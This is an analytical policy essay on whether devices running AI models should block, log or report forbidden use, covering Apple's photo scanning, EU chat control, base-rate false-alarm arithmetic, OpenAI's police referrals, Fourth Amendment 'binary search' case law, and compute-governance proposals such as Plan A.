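In October 2021 fourteen computer scientists, including Hal Abelson, Ross Anderson and Whitfield Diffie, published *Bugs in Our Pockets*, which is still the fullest case against Apple's design. They use the term client-side scanning for any system that examines content on the user's own device and reports what it finds. Their main objection, which would apply even if NeuralHash never made a mistake, is that nothing limits the method to images of child abuse. The phone compares photos with a list of numbers, and a government could demand that Apple add hashes of protest posters or a banned cartoon. Owners could not tell, because they cannot read the list.

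Apple had said it would refuse such demands. Abelson and colleagues did not think a promise was enough, since Apple has to obey the law in the countries where it sells phones. The two-country rule offers some protection against a single government, but less against governments that cooperate.

They also identify a dilemma about secrecy. If the maker hides how the detector works, the public can't check it for errors or abuse. But a detector on a billion phones will not stay secret for long, and offenders who have a copy can test their files against it in private. A company that scans on its own servers has less of this problem, because outsiders never get the program. Putting the detector on the device therefore makes it easier for determined offenders to avoid, while it remains on everybody else's phones.

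Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, disagreed in *Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms* (2022). They saw no reason why client-side scanning could not be safe in many situations, and proposed that child-protection groups in several countries certify the list so that outsiders could verify that no government had added to it. Certification would make secret additions much harder, but it would not stop a parliament from openly passing a law that extends the list, which Abelson and colleagues also feared.

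Apple postponed the photo matching in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022. By August 2023, when Erik Neuenschwander, who ran user privacy at Apple, explained the decision in a letter to a child-safety group, the company had come to agree with much of what its critics had been saying. Neuenschwander wrote that scanning everyone's stored photos would create new openings for data thieves, and that searching for one kind of content could lead to bulk surveillance.

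Apple kept Communication Safety, and in 2023 turned it on by default for children under 13. Without the alert to parents, the feature is a mild form of refusing device. If it mistakes a picture of a sand dune for a naked body, the child only has to tap the screen once more, so the feature doesn't need a threshold of 30 matches.

Abandoning the photo matching also had a downside. In 2023 Apple sent NCMEC 267 reports of suspected abuse material, while Google sent more than a million. Differences between their customers are unlikely to explain a gap that large. Abuse survivors sued Apple in 2024, arguing that pictures of their abuse were still circulating on iCloud because the company had dropped a tool that could have found them.

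### Europe's proposal on private messages

The EU has been arguing about the same idea since May 2022, when the European Commission proposed a regulation that critics call "chat control". It would have let authorities order a messaging company to search its users' messages for known and new images of child abuse, and for attempts by adults to groom children. The company would have sent its findings to a new EU centre, which would have checked them and passed the credible ones to the police.

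On services such as WhatsApp and Signal, only the sender's and recipient's devices can decrypt a message, so the company cannot search messages itself. To obey an order, it would have had to put the detector on people's phones. Signal said it would leave the European market rather than do that.

In November 2023 the European Parliament voted to limit the orders to people or groups under reasonable suspicion and to exempt encrypted messages. The member states didn't agree on their own position until November 2025. They dropped compulsory scanning and let companies keep searching voluntarily, but they also told the Commission to keep reviewing whether compulsion was necessary. Parliament and the member states then had to agree on a final text.

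EU privacy law normally forbids companies to scan private messages, so companies that scanned voluntarily had relied since 2021 on a temporary exemption. In March 2026 Parliament declined to extend it, and it lapsed on 3 April. The permanent law, first proposed to make scanning compulsory, was still under negotiation, which left companies without clear permission to scan, at least for a time.

### A billion devices

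Suppose a government required a suspicion report from every device that can run an AI model. Assume there are a billion such devices, each handling 10 requests a day, and that 1,000 of those 10 billion daily requests break the rule. Assume also that the detector catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags one permitted request in 10,000, a false-alarm rate roughly 300 times lower than that of Rahman and Tajdari's detector of AI training.

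The detector then produces 900 correct flags a day and one million false ones (10 billion divided by 10,000). Only about one flag in 1,100 is correct. There are ten million permitted requests for every forbidden one, so most flags are false even though the detector rarely makes mistakes. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem. For half the flags to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag no more than 900 permitted requests a day, or about one in 11 million.

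The government could hire people to check the flags before the police see them. At a minute each, checking a million flags a day would take more than 2,000 reviewers working eight hours each. They would spend nearly all of that time reading the private requests of people who had done nothing wrong.

A threshold like Apple's is an easier way to reduce false reports. Suppose a device reports only after three flags in one day. If errors are independent, the chance that three particular requests are all wrongly flagged is one in 10,000 cubed, or one in a trillion. There are 120 ways to choose three of a day's ten requests, so the chance that a device makes a false report that day is about 120 in a trillion. Across a billion devices, that makes 0.12 false reports a day, or roughly one every eight days.

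Real errors cluster among certain users, because they depend on what people use AI for. A crime novelist may ask about poison all week, and a doctor who treats abused children may describe injuries in every request. Suppose one owner in a million, a thousand people in all, does work that sets off the detector on half of their requests. Each of them has a 95% chance of reaching three flags in a day. The system then reports about 945 innocent people daily, instead of the 0.12 expected if errors were independent, although this group accounts for 0.5% of the million false flags. It would also report many of the same people again the next day.

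| Rule for reporting | False reports a day | Violations by people who offend once |
|---|---|---|
| Every flag | 1,000,000 | Catches 90% |
| Three flags in a day, independent errors | 0.12 | Catches almost none |
| Three flags in a day, with a thousand owners whose work resembles a violation | About 945 | Catches almost none |

The threshold also protects offenders. Someone who makes a single forbidden request will almost never reach three flags, and if someone makes three, the detector has only a 73% chance of catching them all. The threshold may be acceptable for a crime that people repeat, such as collecting abuse images, and Apple chose its threshold with collections in mind. But it does little against someone who needs to ask only one question about building a weapon.

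### What the police receive

Police in several European countries have published figures on the automated reports that American companies send through NCMEC. The reports' success rates are much better than one in 1,100, but still poor. Germany's federal criminal police, the BKA, received 205,728 of these reports in 2024. About 99,000, or 48%, involved no crime under German law.

The Irish national police received 4,192 reports in 2020, according to figures obtained by the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group. Officers confirmed 852 of them, about 20%, as abuse material, and considered 409 good enough to act on. Another 471 were not abuse material, and included pictures of children playing on a beach. The Council also found that the police kept data on people they had cleared. Patrick Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament who campaigns against scanning, says the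 Swiss federal police estimate that about 80% of automated reports have no criminal relevance.

These percentages are not the detectors' error rates. A report can be useless to the police because the picture is legal in their country, or because the company sent too little information to find anyone. The figures also leave out false flags that company staff discarded before reporting. Much of the scanning looks for copies of known images, which is far easier than judging whether a new request to an AI model breaks the law. A detector for prompts would probably do worse unless people reviewed its flags as carefully.

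Human review doesn't catch every mistake either. In February 2021 a father in San Francisco photographed his small son's swollen groin because a nurse had asked for pictures before a video appointment. His phone copied them to Google's servers, where software flagged them as abuse. A human reviewer confirmed the flag, and Google closed his account and reported him. The police investigated and cleared him, but Google would not restore the account, so he lost years of email and family photos as well as his phone number. The New York Times reported the case in 2022. The software had correctly recognised a picture of a naked child but had no information about the nurse's request, and a more accurate detector of naked children would have flagged the picture too.

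### When an AI company calls the police

AI companies already file suspicion reports on people who use models on their servers. American law requires online providers to report child sexual abuse material to NCMEC when they become aware of it, but does not require them to look for it. OpenAI sent about 75,000 such reports in the first half of 2025, up from fewer than a thousand in the same months of 2024. Part of the rise came from more users and new features that let them upload pictures.

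Companies have had to set their own thresholds for reporting threats of violence. Under the procedure OpenAI described in August 2025, software looks for users who seem to be planning to hurt others and passes their conversations to a small team of reviewers, who can close the account. If the reviewers see an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others, the company may call the police. OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. The number of such cases is another reason for caution about reporting them. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users, or more than a million people a week, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

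On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, killed eight people, most of them at a school. The Wall Street Journal soon reported that OpenAI's software had flagged the attacker's account in June 2025 for descriptions of gun violence. About a dozen employees discussed whether to tell the police, and some wanted to. The company closed the account but made no report, because it saw no sign of a credible and imminent plan. The attacker later opened a second account, which OpenAI found only after the shooting.

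The detector worked in this case, so the failure, if there was one, was in the threshold for reporting. The attack came eight months after the flag, which makes it hard to call the danger imminent in June, and many people describe shootings to a chatbot without hurting anyone. It is also unclear what the police would have done with a report, although they already knew the attacker from earlier visits to the family home.

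Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI to Ottawa, and the justice minister, Sean Fraser, warned that the government would make changes itself if the company did not. OpenAI replied at the end of February that it had loosened its criteria. A user no longer has to mention a target, a method and a time before the company considers the risk imminent enough for a referral. It also promised a direct contact for the Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return. It said that under the new rules it would have reported the account in June 2025.

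The new threshold will catch some people the old one missed, but officers will also visit the homes of more people who were writing fiction or venting. OpenAI did not publish an estimate of either number. Its commitment is also a company policy, which OpenAI can change without asking a legislature.

A law can require reports that identify nobody. California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, covers companion chatbots. From July 2027, their operators must tell the state each year how many times they referred a user to a crisis service, without including personal information. The state can use these figures to judge whether the safeguards work, but not to find a particular user.

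OpenAI's procedure depends on employees who can read a conversation before deciding whether to call anyone. Local AI use involves no such employees, so the maker of a reporting laptop would have to either send each flagged request to reviewers or let the detector contact the police by itself. In the example of a billion devices, if every flag led to a report, strangers would read a million lawful requests a day under the first option, and the police would receive them under the second.

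## Whether a device that reports only violations invades privacy

Much of the trouble with reporting devices comes from false alarms and the strangers who have to check them. Since the 1990s, lawyers have been asking whether such a device would still be a problem if it made no mistakes. Michael Adler's Yale Law Journal article *Cyberspace, General Searches, and Digital Contraband* (1996) describes a "perfect search", in which a program could scan hundreds of millions of files over the internet and would alert the authorities only to files that are illegal to own.

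Lawrence Lessig's *Code v2* (2006) gives a more concrete version, in which the FBI searches for a stolen classified document by releasing a worm, a program that spreads from computer to computer. The worm scans the whole disk of each machine. If it finds the document, it notifies the FBI. If it doesn't, it erases itself. It never interferes with the computer's normal work, and the owner never knows it was there.

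For local AI use, the equivalent is a chip that scans for one forbidden computation, reports it to the police, and keeps no record of anything else it examines. Unlike the worm, the chip stays in the computer, so it repeats the search every time the owner uses a model.

### The case for calling it harmless

Defenders of such a program argue that nobody has a legitimate privacy interest in something illegal, and that the program reveals nothing else. If both claims are true, innocent owners lose no privacy, and the program reveals only what guilty owners had no right to hide. Lessig, who sets out this argument without endorsing it, adds that the program is less intrusive than a police search of a house because it breaks down no doors and reads no private letters.

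American courts accept much of this reasoning. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches and seizures, but the police generally need neither a warrant nor any suspicion to do something that does not count as a search. In *United States v. Place* (1983), the Supreme Court held that letting a trained dog sniff luggage at an airport is not a search. One reason was that a sniff discloses only whether narcotics are present, which *Use of Dogs and Other "Binary" Investigative Techniques to Discover Contraband* describes as particularly important to the court.

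A year later, *United States v. Jacobsen* applied the same idea to a chemical test. Employees of a delivery company had opened a damaged parcel and found white powder, and a federal agent tested a trace of it. The court held that the test was not a search because it could show only whether the powder was cocaine. In *Illinois v. Caballes* (2005), an officer walked a drug-sniffing dog around a car that police had stopped for speeding. The court again found no search, because conduct that reveals only contraband "compromises no legitimate privacy interest".

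In *The Two Unanswered Questions of Illinois v. Caballes*, Simmons calls these techniques binary searches and says that one under development is software that searches e-mail for illegal material. Lessig's worm would fit this description.

### The home and the trespass

The dog sniffs took place at airports and on roads, but a computer may be in a bedroom. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), federal agents pointed a thermal camera at a house and inferred from the heat that someone was growing marijuana inside. The Supreme Court held that this was a search, because in a home "all details are intimate details". In *Caballes*, the Court distinguished the camera from a dog because a camera can also detect lawful activity, such as someone taking a bath.

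The law professor Laurent Sacharoff thinks *Caballes* misread the earlier case. *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Laurent Sacharoff Supporting Petitioner* (Sacharoff, 2026) describes two approaches that courts take. Under the fact-based approach, a court asks whether the particular fact the police learned deserves protection, and drug possession does not. Under the place-based approach, everything inside a home is protected, however trivial or criminal. In *Arizona v. Hicks* (1987), for example, the Supreme Court held that an officer conducted a search by moving a record player to read its serial number, even though the record player was stolen.

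The court has also relied on property rights. In *United States v. Jones* (2012), it held that attaching a GPS tracker to a car was a search because police had physically intruded on someone's property to get information. In *Florida v. Jardines* (2013), it held for a similar reason that bringing a drug dog onto a front porch was a search. Three of the five justices in the majority would also have found an invasion of privacy, while the four dissenters saw none, so the court never settled whether people have a privacy interest in contraband at home.

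Lower courts now disagree about whether a dog sniff at an apartment door is a search. At three in the morning in August 2019, agents in Maryland took a dog to Eric Johnson's apartment door. They used its alert to help get a warrant, and found drugs and a gun. A federal appeals court ruled in 2025 that the sniff was not a search. *United States v. Johnson*, a comment on the ruling in the Harvard Law Review, objects that the court extended the airport and traffic cases to the home with hardly any analysis, and notes that two other appeals courts had ruled the other way. The Supreme Court declined to hear Johnson's appeal (*Order List*, 20 April 2026), which leaves the disagreement in place.

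Two months later, the Supreme Court ruled in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) that police conduct a search when they obtain even a short stretch of a phone's location history from Google. The Court repeated a line from *Kyllo* that Fourth Amendment protection does not depend on the "quality or quantity of information". The ruling favours Sacharoff's place-based approach, but it does not overturn *Caballes*, since location records mostly reveal lawful movements.

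Lessig's worm may also be a trespass, though it is hard to say how much contact by software is enough. Courts have trouble deciding this even for drug dogs. In *State of Idaho v. Shawna Rae Pendleton* (October 2026), the Idaho Supreme Court considered whether a dog had turned a lawful sniff into a search by touching a car's door handle with the tip of its nose. The court reversed an order excluding the drugs from evidence.

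A chip with a factory-fitted detector would avoid the question of trespass, because nobody has to touch the owner's property after the sale. The nearest precedent is *United States v. Karo* (1984), in which drug agents hid a radio beeper in a can of ether before the suspects received it. The court held that hiding the beeper was lawful, but that tracking it inside a house without a warrant was an unlawful search. By that reasoning, fitting the detector would be lawful, but receiving its reports from somebody's home might not be. The Fourth Amendment restrains only the government and those acting for it, so this protection would apply if a law made manufacturers install the detector, but probably not if a manufacturer chose to install it.

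### When the detector is wrong

Drug dogs make many mistakes. The Harvard comment cites an experiment in which between 13% and 18% of alerts to three common drugs were false. The Project for Privacy & Surveillance Accountability (2026), an American campaign group, reports that about 74% of 10,211 alerts on the street in the Australian state of New South Wales were false. Some of those dogs may have smelled real traces, since drug residue can contaminate up to 80% of banknotes, as Sacharoff points out.

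Sacharoff argues that a false alert invades privacy because it falsely accuses the owner of a crime. American law lets people sue over damaging falsehoods about them. An alert can also lead to a full search, as one did at Johnson's apartment, and if the owner is innocent, the search would expose far more than one fact about them.

This objection is weak against the worm, which can recognise an exact copy of a document almost without error, but much stronger against a chip that has to judge new requests to an AI model. Violations are so rare that most of the chip's reports would be false even if its detector were accurate.

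### Whether a computation can be contraband

Adler defines digital contraband as any computer file that people cannot legally possess, apart from narrow authorised exceptions. A video of child sexual abuse qualifies wherever it is and whatever its owner intends. Few AI computations are like that, because a thief and a security researcher may make the same request. A chip that reported such requests would therefore report lawful activity along with crime. *Caballes* distinguished the thermal camera from the drug-sniffing dog on this ground, since the camera could also detect lawful activity. Even under *Caballes*, the government's best precedent, the contraband argument would cover only a small part of what a legislature might want to forbid.

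The doctrine best covers the making of sexual images of children, since the output is contraband as soon as it exists. A legislature could also make a particular model's weights contraband by outlawing their possession. A device could then look for the banned file without examining what anyone did with it. A ban on models therefore fits the doctrine better than a ban on uses, though it would also catch people who had used the model only for harmless purposes.

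Some owners would not know they had the file. Sacharoff makes this point about drugs that guests or earlier tenants leave behind in an apartment. Programs often download their components automatically, so a photo editor could install a banned model on thousands of computers without their owners' knowledge. Even if the detector correctly identified the file on every computer, the police would be investigating people who had committed no crime.

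### What silence reveals and how the list grows

When a program reports only violations, the police also learn something about everyone else, because the absence of a report means that the owner does not have the file. If one owner in 10,000 has it, they learn very little from that absence, since they would already have guessed that a given owner did not have the file. Information theory measures in bits how much uncertainty an answer removes, and the result of a fair coin toss removes one bit. Here the program's answer, a report or no report, removes about 0.0015 bits on average.

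If half of all owners had the file, each answer would reveal one bit of information. Twenty independent answers of that kind would be enough to tell a million people apart, since 2^20 is 1,048,576. The claim that innocent people reveal nothing is therefore very nearly true for a short list of rare crimes, but becomes less true as the list includes more things that ordinary people have.

A drug dog also smells the owner's dinner and laundry, but the Harvard comment notes that this information stays with the dog. A chip would likewise leave most of what it examined unreported, but an update could easily lengthen the list of what it reports. Courts could require that the list contain only contraband, but they could not enforce this if outsiders were unable to read the list, as with Apple's photo matching.

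In its brief to the Supreme Court, the campaign group also worries that if using a device that finds only contraband never counts as a search, the government could put one on every street corner. A detector in every computer would go further, because it would be harder to avoid than one on a street corner.

### Searching without suspicion

Lessig compares the worm to a general warrant, which let officers search private homes without suspecting anybody in particular. The framers of the Fourth Amendment wanted to stop such searches. The worm disturbs no one, so it is acceptable if they objected to the disruption, but it is as bad as a general warrant if they objected to searching people without suspicion. Lessig thinks we cannot tell from history which objection they had, since in 1791 nobody could carry out a general search without disturbing people.

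An English case from 1763 suggests that searches can do harm besides disruption. The government wanted to punish the people responsible for an issue of the newspaper *The North Briton* that had attacked a speech by the king. It issued a warrant that named no suspects, and officials arrested 49 people. One was the author, John Wilkes, a member of Parliament, who sued and won £1,000. A perfect search for the manuscript would have led only to Wilkes and the printers. It would have spared the others, but it would also have made the government much better at punishing its critics.

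Adler describes something similar as a "pocket of privacy" in which people might be free to resist the state. Limits on searches have always protected some evidence of crime along with innocent secrets. The Supreme Court has usually treated this as a regrettable side effect, but Adler asks whether it might be part of the Fourth Amendment's purpose. The obvious reply is that people should repeal bad laws instead, and that the same privacy protects people who abuse children. This reply is reasonable in a working democracy, but most of Wilkes's readers could not vote.

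Modern courts have not settled the matter either. In *Chatrie*, police used a warrant to ask Google which phones were within 150 metres of a robbery. The Supreme Court left a lower court to decide whether that search was lawful, but a federal appeals court in New Orleans has ruled that such warrants are general warrants and always forbidden (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

Lessig then changes the example so that the FBI needs a judge's permission for each computer, but the law requires every computer to be ready to accept the worm. This deals with the lack of suspicion, but the law still obliges people to buy a machine that can report them. The Fifth Amendment would probably not help, because the machine's report is not the owner's testimony. The objection is more a moral one about what people can trust. Crash recorders in cars already provide evidence against drivers, and most drivers put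 up with them. But people confide in an AI model and use it to work out what they think, which is harder to do on a device that might report them.

### The same program, telling nobody

Suppose the worm finds and deletes the forbidden file without sending a message, or the chip stops the forbidden computation without keeping a record. The police learn nothing about anyone, guilty or innocent, so there is no search under the fact-based approach. It is less certain whether there is a search under the place-based approach, but nobody looks at anything in these cases, whereas the officer in *Hicks* looked at the record player.

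| Objection | If the program reports | If it silently deletes or blocks |
|---|---|---|
| The detector makes mistakes | An innocent owner becomes a suspect | An innocent owner loses a file or an answer |
| Lawfulness depends on purpose | Police investigate lawful work | Lawful work stops |
| The list can grow in secret | The state can find its critics | The state can suppress a text but not find its readers |
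| The owner's machine informs on the owner | Applies in full | Disappears |
| The search needs no suspicion | Everyone is under investigation | Everyone is under restriction, but nobody is under investigation |

So the objection about informing no longer applies, and the one about suspicion mostly fails as a complaint about privacy. The other three still apply because they concern what the program forbids and how well it recognises violations, but they become complaints about lost freedom or property rather than lost privacy.

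Silent enforcement also raises legal problems, because deleting a file can be a seizure even if it is not a search. In *Jacobsen*, the Supreme Court treated destroying a trace of powder while testing it as a seizure, though a reasonable one because the amount was so small. Destroying someone's only copy of a manuscript would be harder to justify. The seizure argument is weaker when a device blocks a computation before it happens, because that takes away nothing that already existed.

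If the program stops people from publishing something, it resembles what American lawyers call prior restraint, which courts distrust more than punishment after publication. Lessig recounts how the Supreme Court refused in 1971 to stop the New York Times from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. In 1979 a judge temporarily stopped a magazine from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, but the government dropped the case after a Wisconsin newspaper published similar information. Even to stop that article, the government had to persuade a judge, and the magazine could argue its side. It is unsettled how far these rules would protect a private request to an AI model, but if the program silently blocked the request, no judge would review the decision and the user would have no chance to contest it.

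If a device doesn't show even an error message, the user may not know that there is anything to complain about. Wilkes could sue because officials had arrested him, and the verdict helped to discredit general warrants. If a program had quietly deleted the offending issue from every printer's shop, it would have kept people out of prison but also prevented the lawsuit.

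## The argument that refusal must lead to logging and reporting

A chip that blocks a forbidden computation without telling anyone spares its owner a visit from the police. According to the escalation claim, the government will later add logs to catch people who get around the refusal, and then reports, because nobody will have time to go and read the logs. If that is right, choosing refusal, the mildest of the three designs, only delays logging and reporting.

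### The computer with spyware

The best-known version of the argument is *The Coming War on General Computation*, a talk that the Canadian writer and digital rights campaigner Cory Doctorow (2011) gave to a hackers' congress in Berlin. He began with how lawmakers judge whether they can regulate a tool. Bank robbers use wheels to get away, but nobody asks parliament to redesign the wheel, because nobody can make one that works for everyone except robbers. Parliament could, however, ban hands-free phones in cars, because a car without one is still a car. Doctorow thinks a computer is more like the wheel, but lawmakers tend to think of it as something like a car, with features they can remove one at a time.

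Computing theory supports this argument. A general-purpose computer can run any program that fits in its memory, including one that imitates a different computer, so people can rewrite a forbidden program in endless forms. In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published a proof that no procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it will behave in a given way. The proof does not rule out a detector that is sometimes wrong, or a computer that runs only approved programs, though such a computer is no longer general-purpose.

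In Doctorow's account, companies that say they want a simple appliance therefore build an ordinary computer and add software that prevents the owner from installing programs, seeing which programs are running or shutting them down. Doctorow calls the result a computer with spyware. For example, six million Sony music CDs secretly installed a program on people's computers that watched for and blocked attempts to read the sound files, and hid itself from the owner. Nintendo's 3DS games console checked whether anyone had altered its software and disabled itself if so.

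The other half of the argument is that when such a rule fails, lawmakers add another. A film company encrypts a film and supplies a program that unlocks it only on certain conditions. The company then has to stop people from saving the unlocked film, finding the key inside the program, sharing either, or telling others how they did it. A 1996 treaty led to laws against all of these, but copying kept getting easier. Doctorow compares the process to the nursery rhyme in which a woman swallows a spider to catch a fly, and then a bird to catch the spider. Lawmakers keep going because they can always blame a failure on the last rule not going far enough.

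Doctorow accepts that the harms may be real and admits that some future programs will be frightening. In the talk, he predicts that industries far more serious than entertainment will ask for the same kind of computer because of technologies such as 3D printers and gene-sequencing equipment.

But "spyware" here covers both software that blocks or punishes a forbidden act and software that records what people do. As Doctorow describes them, the Sony program and the Nintendo console were the first kind, and neither kept a record for somebody to read later. They are good evidence that refusal requires control hidden from the owner, which is bad enough, but not that it requires surveillance. Doctorow's example of surveillance is a school district near Philadelphia that gave pupils laptops it could control remotely. The laptops photographed the pupils thousands of times, including at home and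 asleep. But the district had not turned to surveillance after finding refusal too weak. The case shows how easily someone who controls a device can start to watch its owner, which is a reason to fear escalation but doesn't make it unavoidable. The escalation claim therefore depends mainly on the nursery rhyme.

### Two later versions about AI

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, applied similar reasoning to AI in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He argued that a capable model is a general-purpose tool, so its developer can't guarantee that it will be safe in every use. A law that requires models to be safe would therefore have to keep the weights from the public. People could then use AI only through a few approved companies, which would hold a great deal of power.

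In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor criticise nonproliferation, the policy of limiting who can get powerful AI. They argue that monitoring data centres becomes less effective as training gets cheaper, so a government would need increasingly harsh measures to keep the restriction effective.

Howard is mostly worried about concentrated power, and Narayanan and Kapoor about a policy that can't keep up with falling costs. Neither essay's argument depends on laptops that report their owners, but both share with Doctorow the idea that a leak leads to a tighter rule.

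### Five premises

For the escalation claim to be true of a particular limit, five things have to hold:

1. The limit must act on the owner's device, because nothing further away would enforce it.
2. Some owners will defeat the refusal.
3. Those few matter so much that the government can't put up with them.
4. Logging or reporting would catch them.
5. Governments will therefore add logging or reporting.

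Some owners will almost certainly defeat a refusal. Miners got round most of Nvidia's limiter within weeks, and people can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model in minutes. Owners of computers bought before the rule may not need to defeat anything, because those computers have no detector. The other four premises are open to dispute, and whether they hold depends on the limit being enforced.

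### Limits that never reach the home

*AI 2040*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, is the most detailed plan for limiting AI without touching people's computers. Written by Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and four colleagues, it is a year-by-year scenario in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to slow AI down. They delay superintelligence, meaning AI that is smarter than people in every way, until 2040. The AI Futures Project recommends this course, called Plan A, as the least bad plan it knows of. Larsen, Dean and their colleagues put the chance that something like it will happen at 5% to 20%, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours interview with one of them, Daniel Kokotajlo.

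The plan relies on how few companies design or make the best AI chips. The two governments would tell those companies to sell only to licensed customers and would send inspectors to check. They would trace existing chips through sales records and move them to data centres that both countries can audit. *Introducing Plan A*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote a little of the scenario, reports the team's estimate that this would find 98.5% of existing chips. The team also estimates that a secret project using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to become decisive.

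After 2030, the plan would also stop companies from training new open-weight models, but nobody would look for the old ones. In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Alexander argues that there would be no need to check anyone's computer because people could no longer get new open-weight models.

Alexander compares the rules for chips to American rules for addictive medicines such as Xanax. Factories and pharmacies have to register and accept inspections, and doctors find the paperwork maddening, but a month's supply still costs about $14 and most people never notice the system. Alexander guesses that chip making would go from about the 50th percentile of American industries for regulatory annoyance to about the 95th. (A footnote gives three estimates behind this, one of them from an AI model.)

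A laptop would need no licence under this plan. Alexander reports that training one leading model on ordinary devices would mean linking 5% to 10% of the world's phones and computers, which nobody could do in secret. The largest training run so far on scattered machines reached about 0.1% of the scale of a leading model, and even that used specialised AI chips. The plan does identify a danger if production of consumer hardware approaches twice today's level, which would happen in the mid-2030s at current growth rates. Governments might then tax or cap consumer chips, or have manufacturers redesign them so they can't train AI.

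A redesigned chip would not need a detector to refuse training, so a ministry would have no list to change and the chip would have nothing to record.

So enforcement of limits on training the most advanced AI doesn't need to act on the owner's device, at least for now. The same team's newer and more modest proposal, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), doesn't involve private owners either. Under it, AI companies would disclose how they divide their computing power, and an independent auditor would check. The companies would then have to move much of that power from making AI more capable to other work, such as serving customers. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap on capability research from January 2027 would delay the fastest phase of AI progress by about a year.

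Plan A stays out of the home partly by leaving some problems unaddressed. It does nothing about what people ask the models they already have, and by 2030 those models should be much better than today's. *Introducing Plan A* also says that chips and algorithms keep improving, and that agreements of this kind become impossible once people can train a dangerous AI on a university department's equipment. Alexander writes that stopping this progress completely could require "authoritarian-seeming interventions". The plan is instead to finish the job before then, which is sensible but accepts much of what Narayanan and Kapoor say about falling costs.

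### Whether the watching just moves to the data centre

Critics reply that the plan keeps surveillance out of the home by moving people's AI use elsewhere. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026) points out that nearly all AI would run in data centres where governments have physical access to the traffic. If businesses, engineers and political campaigns all depend on AI, access to that traffic is access to almost everything they do. Without new open-weight models, these users would have no comparable model to run themselves.

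The plan does include a privacy rule called zero data retention, under which a company doesn't store what customers type or what the model answers. The critique objects that the rule covers very little. The plan allows the equivalent of up to 100,000 H100 chips worldwide to serve consumers with this guarantee, up to 100 million with a weaker, probabilistic version, and up to 100 billion with none. If the world used all three allowances in full, about one millionth of AI computing would have the firm guarantee and about one thousandth would have the weaker one.

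The other complaint is that the plan has elaborate arrangements to stop either country from cheating on the slowdown, including the power to destroy each other's new computing capacity, but nothing similar to stop a government from quietly dropping the privacy rule. A reader added in the comments that for any plan that spreads power, there is an otherwise identical plan that keeps power for those in charge, and that the governments carrying it out would always prefer the second.

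The authors have answered in several places. The policy analyst Séb Krier complained that the plan equips states for repression. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* argues that the American government can already see into data centres if it wants to, and that the taps on data-centre networks would spread this power by letting other countries and the public see how companies train AI. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that only research should be open and that conversations with a chatbot should stay private. Replying to *Is it Actually a Deal?*, one of the authors said that the plan would still work acceptably without the ban on open-weight models and with far more computing under zero data retention.

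Alexander adds that conversations with AI are hardly private today, since OpenAI's staff read flagged ones. A rule against keeping data would make this review harder. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a survey of the responses, lists authoritarianism among the ten main criticisms. It replies that addressing large problems often has real downsides and that critics should suggest solutions with fewer downsides.

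Governments already have a lot of access. A judge has made OpenAI hand over millions of conversations. But a court order concerns a particular case, and the company can contest it, while a tap is always there. The technical design also partly supports the critics. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes taps that collect enough evidence to identify each separate pass of data through a model. Inspectors would examine random samples of this evidence on computers with no outside connection, which is a real protection. But the possible goals include checking that a data centre runs only approved models, and only for uses that aren't on a blacklist. Equipment installed to verify a treaty about training could therefore also help enforce rules about what customers ask.

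How much people would lose under the plan depends partly on what would happen without it. A commenter sympathetic to the plan noted that only a few technically skilled people run models locally today, and that open-weight models may disappear anyway for commercial reasons. The critique's author agreed that they probably won't survive, but compared them to strong encryption. If enough people use encryption, using it isn't suspicious, and everyone else can switch to it if they ever need it.

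Plan A therefore refutes the claim that refusal on home devices must lead to logging and reporting. It is less reassuring about privacy, because although an owner's laptop would keep no log and send no report, the owner would do most of their important AI work on machines that inspectors can reach.

### A limit of eight chips

A much lower limit on hardware would bring some private owners under supervision. The website If Anyone Builds It, a companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone, suggests making it illegal for individuals to own more than about eight unmonitored H100s from 2024. Nine would cost at least $270,000, so the rule would affect very few people. The website presents the proposal with regret, but argues that a limit set too low would hamper some interesting projects, while one set too high could mean that everyone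 dies. Anyone who accepts that a high limit carries this risk could use the same reasoning to reject almost any limit as too high.

Eight H100s together have 640 gigabytes of memory, which can hold a model of nearly 1.3 trillion parameters at four bits per parameter. That is many times larger than any model that fits on a laptop. The rule would not apply to a person who uses a small model to plan a crime.

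A government could apply the rule when people buy chips, but it would also need to know who already has some and who resells them. Otherwise, several friends could each own eight and pool them in one garage. The word "unmonitored" also implies that people may have more if they accept monitoring. For these few owners, a limit on hardware leads fairly directly to a register and then to inspection. Their number would grow as chips became cheaper. According to the website, better algorithms will also weaken any limit on hardware, which is one reason it calls for a ban on some AI research.

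### How many people get through

Rules about what people ask a finished model do have to act on the device if the model runs there. For these, the number who get past a refusal is easy to write down:

violations = devices × share of owners who try × share of those who succeed

Suppose there are a billion devices, one owner in a million tries to break the rule each year, and 1% of those succeed. Then 1,000 people try and 10 succeed. Without refusal, all 1,000 might have succeeded, so refusal has prevented 99% of violations.

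The last factor can change very quickly, because it depends on whether one person's success helps anyone else. If every owner must do delicate work on their own chip, perhaps one in 10,000 of those who try will manage it, which means one success every ten years. If somebody turns the method into a download, 90% may manage it, which means 900 violations a year. Doctorow says copy protection failed in the second way, because skilled people worked out how to remove it and packaged what they had learned for everyone else.

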